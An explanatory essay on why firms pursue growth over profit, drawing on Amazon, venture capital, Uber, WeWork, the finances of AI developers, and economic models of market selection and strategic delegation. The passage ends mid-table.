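In March 2023, the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies in its two main market segments to compare their returns with their cost of capital, publish a plan to improve, and report on their progress. About half the companies in the top segment had a return on equity below 8% and a market value below book value. The exchange later began naming the companies that had responded. Managers now had to explain publicly why they kept cash, though the exchange did not order them to pay it out.

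Share buybacks reached a record in 2024. The average return on equity of large listed companies was about 9% in the year to March 2025, above the Ito Review's minimum but well below the American level. Regulators have continued to press companies, and in early 2026 the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute expected a further revision of the corporate governance code that would require companies to justify how they allocate capital.

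In a survey by Japan Exchange Group (2026), which owns the Tokyo exchange, companies asked investors to look beyond short-term results and shareholder returns and discuss long-term growth. Managers might ask for this because they have excellent projects, or because they want to keep money that would otherwise go to shareholders.

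## Why do investors fund growth without profit at Amazon and venture-backed companies?

Amazon's shareholders chose to accept years of losses, whereas Japanese shareholders put up with low profits partly because they could not remove the managers. Amazon's shareholders bought the shares knowing that its founder, Jeff Bezos, meant to put growth first. Owners who expect growth to bring higher profits later may want it as much as managers do.

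### Amazon's losses and its cash

Amazon's revenue in 1996 was $15 million, according to one of its later letters to shareholders. Bezos set out the company's policy the following year in his first shareholder letter, which Quartz has reprinted. Amazon would make "bold rather than timid investment decisions" wherever it saw a good enough chance of leading a market. If it had to choose between good-looking accounts and the present value of future cash flows, it would "take the cash flows". This is value maximization, and Amazon still repeats the promise on its *Corporate governance* page.

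Amazon's annual reports give these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Net profit | Cash from operations | Spending on property and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.8 | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2003 | 5.3 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 2014 | 89.0 | −0.2 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 2020 | 386.1 | 21.3 | 66.1 | 40.1 |
| 2024 | 638.0 | 59.2 | 115.9 | 83.0 |

In 2014 Amazon reported a loss, although its operations brought in $6.8 billion of cash. It had deducted about $4.7 billion for depreciation of assets it had bought earlier and $1.5 billion for shares it gave to employees, neither of which used cash that year. Amazon also collects money from customers before it pays its suppliers, so growth brings in cash.

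The cash figure somewhat overstates how well the company did. It doesn't count the shares Amazon gave to employees, which left the other owners with a smaller fraction of the business. The last column also leaves out about $4 billion of equipment that Amazon acquired through leases in 2014.

Profit can also make a company look better than it is. In the 2004 letter, Bezos described an imaginary company whose machine costs $160 million, lasts four years and brings in $50 million of cash a year. After $40 million of annual depreciation, each machine earns $10 million a year in profit. If the company doubles its number of machines every year, its annual profit rises from $10 million to $80 million by the fourth year, but by then it has spent $530 million more than it has taken in. Owners who require a 12% return lose about $8 million of value on every machine.

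Much of Amazon's later profit came from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. AWS's heavy capital spending reduced free cash flow at first. According to the letter Amazon published in 2026, a senior leader at a 2014 planning review asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" In 2024, AWS brought in 17% of Amazon's revenue and 58% of its operating profit.

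Amazon looks like a case of deferred profit, but the success of AWS, its cloud computing business, is weaker evidence for this than it seems. AWS didn't exist when investors funded Amazon's losses in the 1990s, so its success can't show that those losses were a good investment at the time. Webvan, an online grocer, also asked investors to be patient while it expanded, and it went bankrupt in 2001. Amazon's decision to cut about 1,300 jobs and close warehouses in early 2001 is better evidence, because managers who wanted size for its own sake would have resisted it. But Amazon was short of money and may have had little choice.

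### How a growing loss can add value

Early customers can be worth more than they pay at first. A growing company can spread high fixed costs, such as software development, over more customers, and its workers may learn to do the job more cheaply. Some products have network effects, so each user gains when others join, and some have switching costs, which make customers reluctant to leave.

Suppose a company sells accounting software by subscription. It spends $300 on advertising and discounts to win a customer, who then brings in $120 a year after the cost of serving them. Each year, 20% of customers leave. At a 10% discount rate, a new customer is worth $120 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or $400, so each one adds $100 to the company's value. If 40% left each year, a new customer would be worth only $240, and each one would reduce the company's value by $60.

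The table shows what happens if the company doubles its recruitment every year.

| Year | New customers | Profit if 20% leave | Value added if 20% leave | Profit if 40% leave | Value added if 40% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | −$18.0m | $10m | −$18.0m | −$6m |
| 2 | 200,000 | −$26.4m | $20m | −$28.8m | −$12m |
| 3 | 400,000 | −$45.1m | $40m | −$53.3m | −$24m |
| 4 | 800,000 | −$84.1m | $80m | −$104.0m | −$48m |

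The company adds more value every year if its customers are loyal, even though its losses grow. If they are disloyal, it destroys value, but its accounts are the same as with loyal customers in the first year and only slightly worse in the second.

A later profit doesn't prove that the early losses paid off, either. If the company stops recruiting customers after four years, it earns about $125 million in the fifth year with loyal customers, but it still earns about $82 million with disloyal ones. To judge whether the losses paid off, investors have to follow each year's new customers separately and compare what they bring in with what it cost to win them.

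Rivals can also eliminate most of the gain. If several companies know that a customer is worth $400, they may bid up the cost of winning one until little of the $100 is left.

In 2003, Amazon aimed for much lower margins on jewelry than were normal in that industry. Bezos expected customers to notice over time, and thought this would produce more value for shareholders. A firm that maximized sales would also have set low prices, so we can't tell from the prices alone whether Amazon was pursuing sales or shareholder value.

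### When managers give the stock market what it wants

Managers may also pursue growth because investors reward it. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, modelled a manager who divides effort between increasing sales and improving margins, for example by cutting costs. Leaving out luck, the year's profit has two parts:

profit from sales = a × e × q

profit from margins = a × (1 − e)

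Here a is the manager's ability, e is the share of effort that goes into sales, and q is the size of the market. A manager who cared only about profit would put all their effort into growth if q were above 1, and into margins if q were below 1.

But this manager owns shares, plans to sell some soon, and so cares about the current share price. Investors can't observe ability or effort directly, so they judge ability from results. A manager's ability shows most clearly in whatever the manager is working on. (Poor French is weak evidence about a student's talent for languages if the student has been studying Spanish.) So if investors believe a company is pursuing growth, they pay more attention to its sales, which gives the manager a reason to keep pursuing growth. A belief that the company is improving its margins can be self-fulfilling in the same way.

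Suppose that luck varies as much as ability does, that half of any luck carries over to the next year, and that the manager values a dollar of future profit in the share price at 50 cents. Either strategy can then sustain itself when q is between about 0.90 and 1.10. At q = 0.95, a manager of average ability, set at 1, would raise profit from 0.95 to 1 by switching to margins. But sales would disappoint investors, and the lower share price would cost the manager about 0.11, more than the 0.05 gain in profit, so the manager sticks with growth. If the manager valued a dollar of future profit at 90 cents, the range would widen to between about 0.85 and 1.16.

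Growth also uses up the supply of new customers, so q falls over time. In the model, the company keeps expanding after it should have begun shifting toward margins, then switches abruptly. While it focuses on margins, demand builds up again, and the company may eventually return to growth.

Aghion and Stein use Amazon as their example. Bezos wrote in the 2001 annual report that the company had spent four years with a "single-minded focus on growth" and then just under two years almost entirely on lowering costs. Analysts changed their emphasis at about the same time. In February 1999, an analyst at Bear Stearns wrote that gross margins mattered in ordinary retail but not online. By March 2001, an analyst at Lehman Brothers wanted Amazon to raise its gross margins.

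In the model, a company can expand too far even if its manager has no preference for growth and its investors are fully rational. It is less clear that this happened at Amazon. The crash in technology shares in 2000 made money scarce and could explain why Bezos and the analysts changed course. Bezos also owned about 40% of the company after its 1997 listing, so he had less reason than most managers to sacrifice its long-term value for the current share price.

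### Why venture funds push for speed

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and usually have about ten years to sell them and return the money to their own investors. They lose money on most of these companies and depend on large gains from a few. The venture firm Correlation Ventures examined more than 21,000 investments made between 2004 and 2013. About 65% returned less than the investor had put in, and 4% returned at least ten times as much.

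A fund with such odds has good reason to want a promising company to grow quickly, because one large success can cover the losses from many failures. The founder may be more cautious, like the bakery founder who required a 12% return, but that disagreement alone doesn't mean the fund wants too much growth.

The way funds pay their managers can push those managers further toward funding fast growth. Suppose a $100 million fund buys 20% of each of 20 startups, and its managers keep 20% of any overall profit. Each startup can follow a careful plan that would make it worth $30 million, or expand at full speed, with a 5% chance of becoming worth $500 million and a 95% chance of failing. Expanding at full speed makes it worth $25 million on average.

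If every startup follows the careful plan, the fund's shares are worth $120 million and its managers earn $4 million. If every startup expands at full speed, the fund only breaks even on average, but its managers can expect to earn about $7.2 million. They share in the profit when two or more startups succeed, and they don't share in the losses when none do. The conflict that Marris described between managers and shareholders reappears here between the managers of the fund and the people whose money they invest. (Fund managers also need good results to raise their next fund, which restrains them somewhat.)

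In a 2024 article, Saerom Lee and Daniel Kim studied job advertisements by about 38,000 American startups and treated a startup's first advertisements for managers or salespeople as a sign that it had begun to scale up. Startups that began scaling up within a year of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail than those that waited. This association disappeared among startups that ran A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results.

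This suggests that the danger is expanding before the company knows what its customers want. But startups that hire early may also be in more crowded markets, where more companies fail anyway. And a higher failure rate alone wouldn't persuade a venture fund to slow down, since the fund could still profit if the successes were large enough.

### Uber and WeWork

Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, the year it listed its shares, and first earned a yearly operating profit in 2023. In 2024 it made an operating profit of $2.8 billion on revenue of $44 billion. WeWork, which rented office buildings and sublet space in them, lost about $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion in 2018. Investors valued it at $47 billion in early 2019, but it abandoned its planned stock market listing that September because it could not find buyers near that price. It went bankrupt in 2023.

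Uber had a better reason than WeWork to expect that size would help. When more drivers join in a city, passengers wait less, so more passengers use the app and drivers spend less time idle. This advantage is limited because drivers and passengers can easily use a rival's app as well. By contrast, a WeWork member in Berlin gained little from another building in Boston, and WeWork had to pay for rent, furniture and staff at each new building.

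Shrinking was also much harder for WeWork than for Uber. WeWork signed leases of about 15 years and rented out the space for far shorter periods. By mid-2019 it owed $47 billion in future rent, while its customers had committed to paying it only $4 billion. Uber's drivers supplied their own cars, so Uber could leave a market more cheaply. It sold its Chinese business in 2016 and its Southeast Asian business in 2018 in exchange for shares in local rivals.

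Those exits suggest that managers were deferring profit, since they would have kept competing if they cared only about size. But Uber's eventual profit doesn't show that its expansion was worth the cost. Someone who bought its shares at the 2019 listing had earned only about 5% a year by the end of 2024.

WeWork is harder to classify. Its founder, Adam Neumann, wanted to expand very quickly and had enough votes to overrule the other shareholders, but its largest investor, the Japanese company SoftBank, also wanted rapid expansion. Both may have believed that growth would be profitable. However, Neumann had reportedly taken out about $700 million through share sales and loans before the failed listing, so he stood to lose less than the investors who came later.

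### Are the losses an attack on competitors?

A company can also sell below cost to drive out rivals and then raise prices, a strategy called predatory pricing. American courts have been sceptical of it. In 1986 the Supreme Court noted a consensus among scholars that firms rarely try it and even more rarely succeed. Since 1993, plaintiffs have had to prove that the prices were below cost and that the company was likely to recoup its losses later.

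In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), the legal scholar Lina Khan argued that this test is poorly suited to Amazon. Investors who reward growth let a company lose money for years, and a company that sells many products can recoup its losses on products that a court isn't examining. Khan's best-known example is Quidsi, which ran the website Diapers.com. After Quidsi turned down Amazon's offer to buy it, Amazon cut its diaper prices by up to 30%. Amazon bought Quidsi in 2010 and later reduced its discounts.

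Critics such as Joshua Wright, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, reply that low prices benefit customers, and that courts might discourage ordinary price cuts if they dropped the recoupment test. Quidsi's later history also fits the theory badly. Amazon closed Quidsi's websites in 2017 because it could not make them profitable. By then, Quidsi's co-founder Marc Lore had started another online retailer, Jet.com, and sold it to Walmart for about $3 billion. If new competitors can enter a market that easily, no company can charge monopoly prices for long.

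Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein gave the argument a different basis in *Venture Predation* (2023). They pointed out that a venture fund can profit even if the company never recoups its losses, as long as the fund sells its shares to someone who believes the company will recoup them.

Suppose a startup spends $2 billion on discounts and will be worth $20 billion if it drives out its rivals. If the true chance of success is 5%, the campaign is worth $1 billion, half its cost. But if later investors think the chance is 30%, they will value the startup at $6 billion. A fund that owns 10% can then sell its shares for $600 million before anyone knows whether the campaign worked. Wansley and Weinstein discuss both Uber and WeWork, and early Uber investors sold shares to SoftBank more than a year before the company went public.

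This explains why a fund might finance losses that destroy value, but only if later investors overestimate the company's prospects, which they don't always do, as WeWork's failed listing shows. Prices below cost also don't establish what anyone intended, because the software company in the earlier example would give the same discounts to win loyal customers even if it had no rivals to drive out.

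### AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are spending far more than Amazon or Uber did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before listing its shares. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was still private in November, and most of its figures come from journalists who saw documents meant for investors. The quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

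| 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $6.7bn | $10bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all the sales it makes through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic's adjusted margin also leaves out the cost of shares for employees and some charitable charges. With those included, Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

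Accounting profit is especially misleading here. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. But $72.4 billion of that loss was a charge recorded because notes convertible into Anthropic's shares had become more valuable. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

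Anthropic's third-quarter loss had a more ordinary cause, which was heavy spending on computing power under short-term contracts. This spending was about $5 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic expects to replace this computing power with cheaper long-term capacity, and if that works out, it will have deferred profit. It has committed to spend about $895 billion to secure that capacity and other supplies.

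At the third-quarter rate, that is about 13 years of revenue. WeWork's rent commitments came to about 15 years of its revenue in early 2019. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has a similar mismatch, because its customers can leave at any time. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in other ways, since its revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But it needs much of that growth to continue. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

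OpenAI's losses are larger, at about $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its planned spending on computing grew by more than 40% between February and July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Investors kept funding this spending, and in November OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

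OpenAI earns more from its customers as a group than it spends serving them. Long Yue (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the company had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion providing its service, which left $2.2 billion. OpenAI also spent $8.6 billion on research and development, including training new models.

Whether that research is an investment depends on how long its results last. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and brings in $5 billion a year after the cost of running it. At a 10% discount rate, that income is worth about $12.4 billion if customers use the model for three years, but only $8.7 billion if a rival's better model replaces it after two. In the second case, the company would have to keep spending just to keep its customers, and faster revenue growth would not mean that profit would follow.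 An outsider could test this by comparing what each model earned over its life with what it cost to develop.

Investors have put a high price on the more optimistic outcome. PitchBook (2026) estimated that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The company then raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO (CBS News, 2026), and its market value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading (Constantin, 2026). This shows that shareholders want Anthropic to grow, but not that it is growing at the best rate for them. The bakery chain in the Marris example was also worth more than its capital while its managers were expanding it too fast.

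Anthropic's managers may have their own reasons to expand or hold back. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. If it gave up some of its value for that purpose, it would be neither deferring profit nor growing for its managers' sake. But outsiders would struggle to tell a sincere judgment about the mission from a preference for growth, particularly since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

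Public shareholders have little power over how fast Anthropic grows. A trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the directors, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to all shareholders. A shareholder who thought Anthropic was growing too fast could sell their shares but could not vote out its managers.

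## Does competition select firms that seek growth over firms that maximize profit?

Competitors might stop managers from putting growth first where shareholders can't. A firm that wastes money on expansion should lose customers and capital to better-run rivals, and if enough such firms fail, their managers' preferences will stop mattering. In this process, which economists call market selection, some firms survive and gain share while others shrink or fail, depending on their results rather than their managers' intentions.

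### The argument that only profit maximizers survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that an economy selects successful firms even though nobody can know in advance which decision will earn the most. He compared this to thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. An economist who knows which road has gas can predict the route without knowing the travelers' plans.

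In Alchian's account, a firm needs a positive profit to survive, but not the highest possible profit. It only has to do better than its actual competitors. In a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." A growth-seeking firm could therefore survive among other growth-seeking firms.

Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins. Each pair plays until the scores are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, purely by chance. A company that has lasted a century may likewise be one of the few, among many that started, that survived by luck.

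Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that a business whose behavior happens to maximize profit will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Any other business will tend to lose resources and need outside money to survive. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, even if no manager was trying to.

Friedman's version can hold under certain conditions. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, modelled an industry in which a new firm enters every period, picks its output at random and never changes it. A firm leaves when its accumulated profit turns negative. New entrants push prices down until a firm can break even only if it has the best technology and the best markets and happens to have picked the most profitable output. But the result requires very small firms, low entry costs and endless entry into an industry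 whose underlying conditions never change.

### Winter's objections

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions Friedman's conclusion requires. As Tokumaru explains in *Innovation and Organization*, Winter distinguished between what a firm does and the rule it uses to decide. Markets reward actions, and different rules can produce the same action.

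In Baumol's model, high enough overhead forces a sales maximizer to charge the same price as a profit maximizer, so competition can't then remove one kind of firm and spare the other. If overhead later falls, the sales maximizer will cut its price again. Competition can select between them only if conditions change enough to make them behave differently, and stay that way until the weaker firms have failed.

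As successful firms grow, they also bid up the price of inputs and push down the price of what they sell, so the rule that was most profitable at the start may not be the most profitable later. Penrose had made a similar objection in 1952, arguing that firms deliberately try to change their environment. A less profitable rule can also remain common if most new firms follow it, even though many of the firms that use it fail.

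Tokumaru describes two simulations that support Winter's doubts. In Ulrich Witt's 1986 simulation, profit maximizers earned the most but survived less well than firms that followed simpler rules and adapted as they went. The profit maximizers had chosen almost exactly the right scale for current demand, which left them little margin when demand changed unexpectedly. In a 2002 simulation by Lee and Deguchi, profit maximizers competed with firms that maximized market share and firms that maximized technical progress, and none of the three types took over the industry. The results of simulations depend on the settings their designers choose, so these two are evidence that selection can fail to favour profit maximizers, but not of how often it fails to.

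### How faster growth compounds

Suppose two bakery chains each start with $100 million of capital. One grows at 4% a year, the best rate for shareholders in the Marris example, and the other at 7%. After 50 years, the slower chain has about $711 million of capital and the faster one has $2.95 billion:

(1.07 / 1.04)^50 ≈ 4.1

The faster chain can come to dominate without any other chain failing. If it starts alongside ten slow ones of the same size, its share of the eleven chains' combined capital rises from 9% to 29% after 50 years and 63% after 100. Managers who put growth first would then control most of the industry's capital, even though they run only one of the eleven chains.

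This assumes above all that the returns on the extra investment do not fall. The faster chain earns 11.2% on its capital and retains 63% of its profit. Suppose good sites run out after 20 years and its profit rate falls to 4%. Even if it then retains all its profit, it can grow by only 4% without outside money. That matches the slower chain's growth, so it stays about 1.8 times as large. If its profit rate falls further, the slower chain starts to catch up.

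A fairly small additional risk of failure is enough to cancel the faster chain's three-point advantage in growth. If slow chains never fail and fast ones have a 2.8% chance of failing each year, about 24 of 100 fast chains will be left after 50 years. Each will be 4.1 times as large as a slow chain, but together they will have no more capital than 100 slow chains.

### Why a profit maximizer eventually fails

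Retaining profit can also make a firm safer, because the money helps it through bad years. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models this with a firm whose earnings vary at random and whose entrepreneur decides how much to pay out. The firm fails when its capital runs out.

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected discounted value of everything the firm pays out, so their profit maximizer is a value maximizer. They prove that such a firm is certain to fail in finite time, while many firms that pay out less have a chance of surviving forever.

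A value maximizer eventually fails because it limits its reserves. Each additional dollar it keeps reduces the chance of failure by less than the dollar before, and additional capital earns less than the market interest rate in the model. At some point, owners would rather have the next dollar now, so the firm pays out everything above that level. A long enough run of losses would exhaust these limited reserves, and given unlimited time, such a run will come.

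A simple example separates the two policies. Suppose a firm's reserves rise by 1 each quarter with probability 0.6 and otherwise fall by 1. It starts with 3 and fails at zero. If it never pays anything out, its chance of surviving forever is:

1 − (0.4 / 0.6)^3 ≈ 0.70

Most of the firm's risk of ruin falls in its first few years. If it survives them, it will probably have built up more reserves than any likely run of losses could use up. A firm that caps its reserves never becomes that safe and is certain to be ruined eventually.

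But it may take a very long time:

| Cap on reserves | Average time until ruin |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 years |
| 6 | 26 years |
| 10 | 148 years |
| 20 | about 8,800 years |

If owners discount the future by 2% a quarter, the cap that maximizes the firm's value is 6, so the firm will last 26 years on average. More patient owners would choose a higher cap.

A firm doesn't have to stop paying dividends to have a good chance of surviving. For a firm with steady payouts and no change in its average earnings, Dutta and Radner give this formula:

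chance of surviving forever = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y / s)

Here m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is the starting reserve and s is the variance of yearly earnings, a measure of how much they fluctuate. Suppose a bakery chain has $50 million in cash and earns $12 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Its chance of surviving forever is 95% if it pays out nothing, 78% if it pays out $6 million a year and 39% if it pays out $10 million a year. If it pays out $12 million or more a year, it is sure to fail eventually.

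Dutta and Radner argue that the survivors can raise money, even though investors would prefer to fund a value maximizer, because very good opportunities are scarce. Suppose each dollar invested could be worth $1.50 to investors in one chain, $1.30 in another and $1.10 in a third. If investors have enough money to fund all three, they may have to accept a return of $1.10 per dollar. The founder of the best chain can offer them $1.10 per dollar and keep the rest in the firm as a reserve. Every founder would have to maximize value only if others could copy the best chain immediately and without limit.

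New value maximizers keep entering the market, but Dutta and Radner show that they eventually become a negligible share of all firms. This could take centuries, and few industries stay recognizable for that long. Suppose 10 value maximizers enter each year and last 26 years on average, while one other firm enters each year and survives forever. About 260 value maximizers will usually be in business, so the permanent survivors will need 260 years to match them in number.

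The theory also assumes that a firm closes when it runs out of money. In practice, investors can rescue a firm that has good prospects, or buy its shops and keep them open. Dutta and Radner answer that rescues are expensive, and that if each one costs more than the last, the owners will eventually prefer to close the firm.

A more serious limitation for the growth theory is that a firm can survive in this model by hoarding cash. Dutta and Radner's result favours firms that retain more profit than is best for their owners, but managers can leave that profit in the bank, as many Japanese companies did in the 1990s. A growth maximizer that spends every retained dollar on new shops may have no more cash than a value maximizer when a bad year comes. It could sell some shops, but probably slowly and at a poor price.

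### Why Blume and Easley favour profit maximizers

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their main model, firms grow only by reinvesting what they earn, nothing happens by chance, and a firm that doubles its inputs doubles its output. If two owners are equally patient, the one whose firm consistently earns the higher return drives the other out of the market.

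However, Blume and Easley use "profit maximizer" differently from Dutta and Radner. For Blume and Easley, it means a firm that earns as much as it can from whatever money its owner puts in. How much the owner puts in is a separate decision that depends on the owner's patience. A firm whose managers run every shop efficiently but retain more profit than their shareholders want would count as a profit maximizer for Blume and Easley but not for Dutta and Radner.

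| | Blume and Easley | Dutta and Radner |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of a profit maximizer | Highest return on the money invested | Highest discounted value of payouts |
| Luck | None | Earnings vary at random |
| Return on additional capital | Does not fall as the firm grows | Less than the interest rate |
| How a firm loses | Its share of capital shrinks toward zero | Its capital runs out |

Without luck, a firm doesn't need reserves. If additional capital earns as much as existing capital, the firm also has no particular size at which it should stop reinvesting. Blume and Easley's model therefore lacks the two causes of failure in Dutta and Radner's.

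Under Blume and Easley's own results, competition can favor growth-seekers. They show that when two firms are about equally profitable, the one with the more patient owner wins, and that enough patience can make up for a somewhat lower return. By the growth identity, a chain that earns 12% and retains half its profit grows by 6% a year, while one that earns 10% and retains 70% grows by 7%. If they start at the same size, the less profitable chain is 1.6 times as large after 50 years.

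Managers who prefer growth retain profit much as they would if their shareholders were unusually patient. I think Blume and Easley's model therefore favours an efficient growth-seeking firm over an equally efficient firm that pays out more. It doesn't favour managers who expand into businesses they run badly, unless they reinvest enough to make up for the lower return.

Selection can also favor inefficient firms in their model because prices change as firms grow. In one example, four firms make two goods that customers want in fairly fixed proportions. Two specialists could together supply both goods most efficiently, while the other two firms make a more even mix but waste some inputs. When one specialist grows too large, it produces too much of its good, the price collapses and it makes a heavy loss. If customers are sufficiently unwilling to substitute one good for the other, these price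 swings drive out both specialists and leave only the inefficient firms. Even a specialist that enters with a third of all the firms' capital can lose it.

Adding investors doesn't reliably fix this. If all of them predict prices correctly, they never fund an inefficient firm. But Blume and Easley construct an example in which one investor always puts an eighth of their savings into an inefficient firm. The other investor expects prices to already be at their long-run level, and drives out the mistaken investor only if they start with more than 99.9% of the wealth. Mistaken investors can thus keep an inefficient firm going indefinitely, which matters for firms that depend on investors' belief in future growth.

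### How a sales target can raise profit

Baumol's model leaves out how rivals react to one another. John Vickers (1985), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), and Steven Sklivas (1987) showed that these reactions can make a sales target profitable. Owners who want the highest profit may earn more by telling their manager to pursue something other than profit. Economists call this strategic delegation.

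Suppose two companies sell the same product at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars, where Q is their combined output in thousands of units. Each unit costs $20 to make, and there is no overhead. If both managers maximize profit, each company makes about 26,700 units and earns $711,000.

If one company commits its manager to maximizing sales revenue, that manager ignores production costs and makes 40,000 units. The rival expects this and cuts its output to 20,000, because producing more would push the price too low. The company with the sales target earns $800,000, and its rival earns $400,000.

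The rival's owners have the same incentive to set a sales target, and if both do so, both lose:

| Managers' aims | Output (thousands) | Price | Profit ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 26.7 and 26.7 | $46.67 | 711 and 711 |
| One maximizes sales, one profit | 40 and 20 | $40.00 | 800 and 400 |
| Both maximize sales | 33.3 and 33.3 | $33.33 | 444 and 444 |
| Both put 80% weight on sales, 20% on profit | 32 and 32 | $36.00 | 512 and 512 |

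If owners can choose only between the two pure aims, a sales target is better whatever the other company does. If they can choose any mixture, both companies end up with the mixture in the last row, where neither can gain by changing only its own manager's aim. Each then earns $512,000, well below the $711,000 each could earn if both managers maximized profit.

This could affect which companies survive. Suppose each company also has $420,000 of overhead. Two profit maximizers would do well, but a profit maximizer facing a rival with a sales target would lose $20,000 a year. If its owners didn't change its manager's aim, it would eventually fail. Two companies with sales targets would each still make $24,000.

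The strategy works only if the rival believes the commitment and responds to it. If the rival kept making 26,700 units, the company with the sales target would earn $611,000 before overhead, $100,000 less than if it had maximized profit. A secret bonus plan, or one that the board could easily cancel, would therefore be of little use.

When companies with somewhat different products compete by setting prices, a rival responds to an aggressive manager by cutting its price instead of its output. Fershtman, Judd and Sklivas found that owners in this case do better by encouraging their managers to hold back sales.

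A company can also outlast its rivals by hurting them more than it hurts itself. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that, because of such "spiteful" behaviour, profit maximizers are not necessarily the best survivors when firms have market power. Suppose two companies each have $420,000 of overhead, and one expands to 40,000 units while the other keeps making 26,700. The expanding company's profit falls from $291,000 to $113,000, but its rival makes a $64,000 loss and may have to close. In an industry with hundreds of small firms, no single firm could push the price down enough to do this.

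In strategic delegation, a sales target that makes the rival retreat raises the company's value. Owners should welcome such a target, so it is not evidence that managers prefer growth. But spiteful expansion, like predatory pricing, benefits the owners only if the company later recoups its losses.

### When growth-seekers win, and what their owners gain

Growth-seeking firms are most likely to take over an industry if additional investment keeps earning nearly as much as existing capital and firms pay for most of their growth out of profit. It also helps if takeovers are expensive. Having only a few large rivals can give growth-seekers an advantage too, provided those rivals retreat when the growth-seekers expand.

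Firms that seek growth are likely to lose to firms that maximize profit where good opportunities soon run out, or where new firms can easily copy the best methods. In the industry Luo models, for example, entry pushes the highest possible profit almost to zero, so any firm that gives up profit for size makes a loss.

The owners of a growth-seeking firm may end up poorer than the owners of a slower-growing rival, even if their firm becomes much larger. After 50 years, the bakery chain that grows at 7% has 4.1 times as much capital as the one that grows at 4%, and its market value is 3.5 times as high. But the slower chain has paid much larger dividends for most of that time. If both chains' owners reinvested their dividends elsewhere at 10%, the slower chain's owners would be about 17% richer.

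Firms that put survival first can likewise become common without their owners becoming rich. Dutta and Radner describe a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which such firms come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

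## Do firms that grow first become profitable later?

A growth-seeking firm can outgrow its rivals for decades only if its expansion keeps paying for itself. Amazon's early shareholders bet that the company could grow first and profit later. Researchers have tested this idea on large samples of ordinary firms, most of them small.

### Growth first or profit first

Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, compared Australian and Swedish firms that started with high growth but not high profit with those that started with high profit but not high growth. In both countries, the high-profit firms were about two to three times as likely to end up with both.

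Davidsson, Steffens and Fitszimmons (2005), in *Om hönor och ägg* ("On hens and eggs"), had already presented the Australian figures. They used official data on firms with fewer than 200 employees, about 3,500 in each comparison. They measured growth by sales, relative to the industry average, and profit by the share of sales that a firm kept. The table shows where the firms of 1995 ended up. (The rest had middling results, were in the high-growth group or had closed.)

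| Later position | Growth first, 1 year | Profit first, 1 year | Growth first, 3 years | Profit first, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth and high profit | 9.6% | 28.1% | 9.0% | 16.7% |
| High profit only | 4.6% | 29.1% | 5.5% | 25.1% |
| Low growth and low profit | 31.7% | 9.1% | 23.2% | 10.6% |

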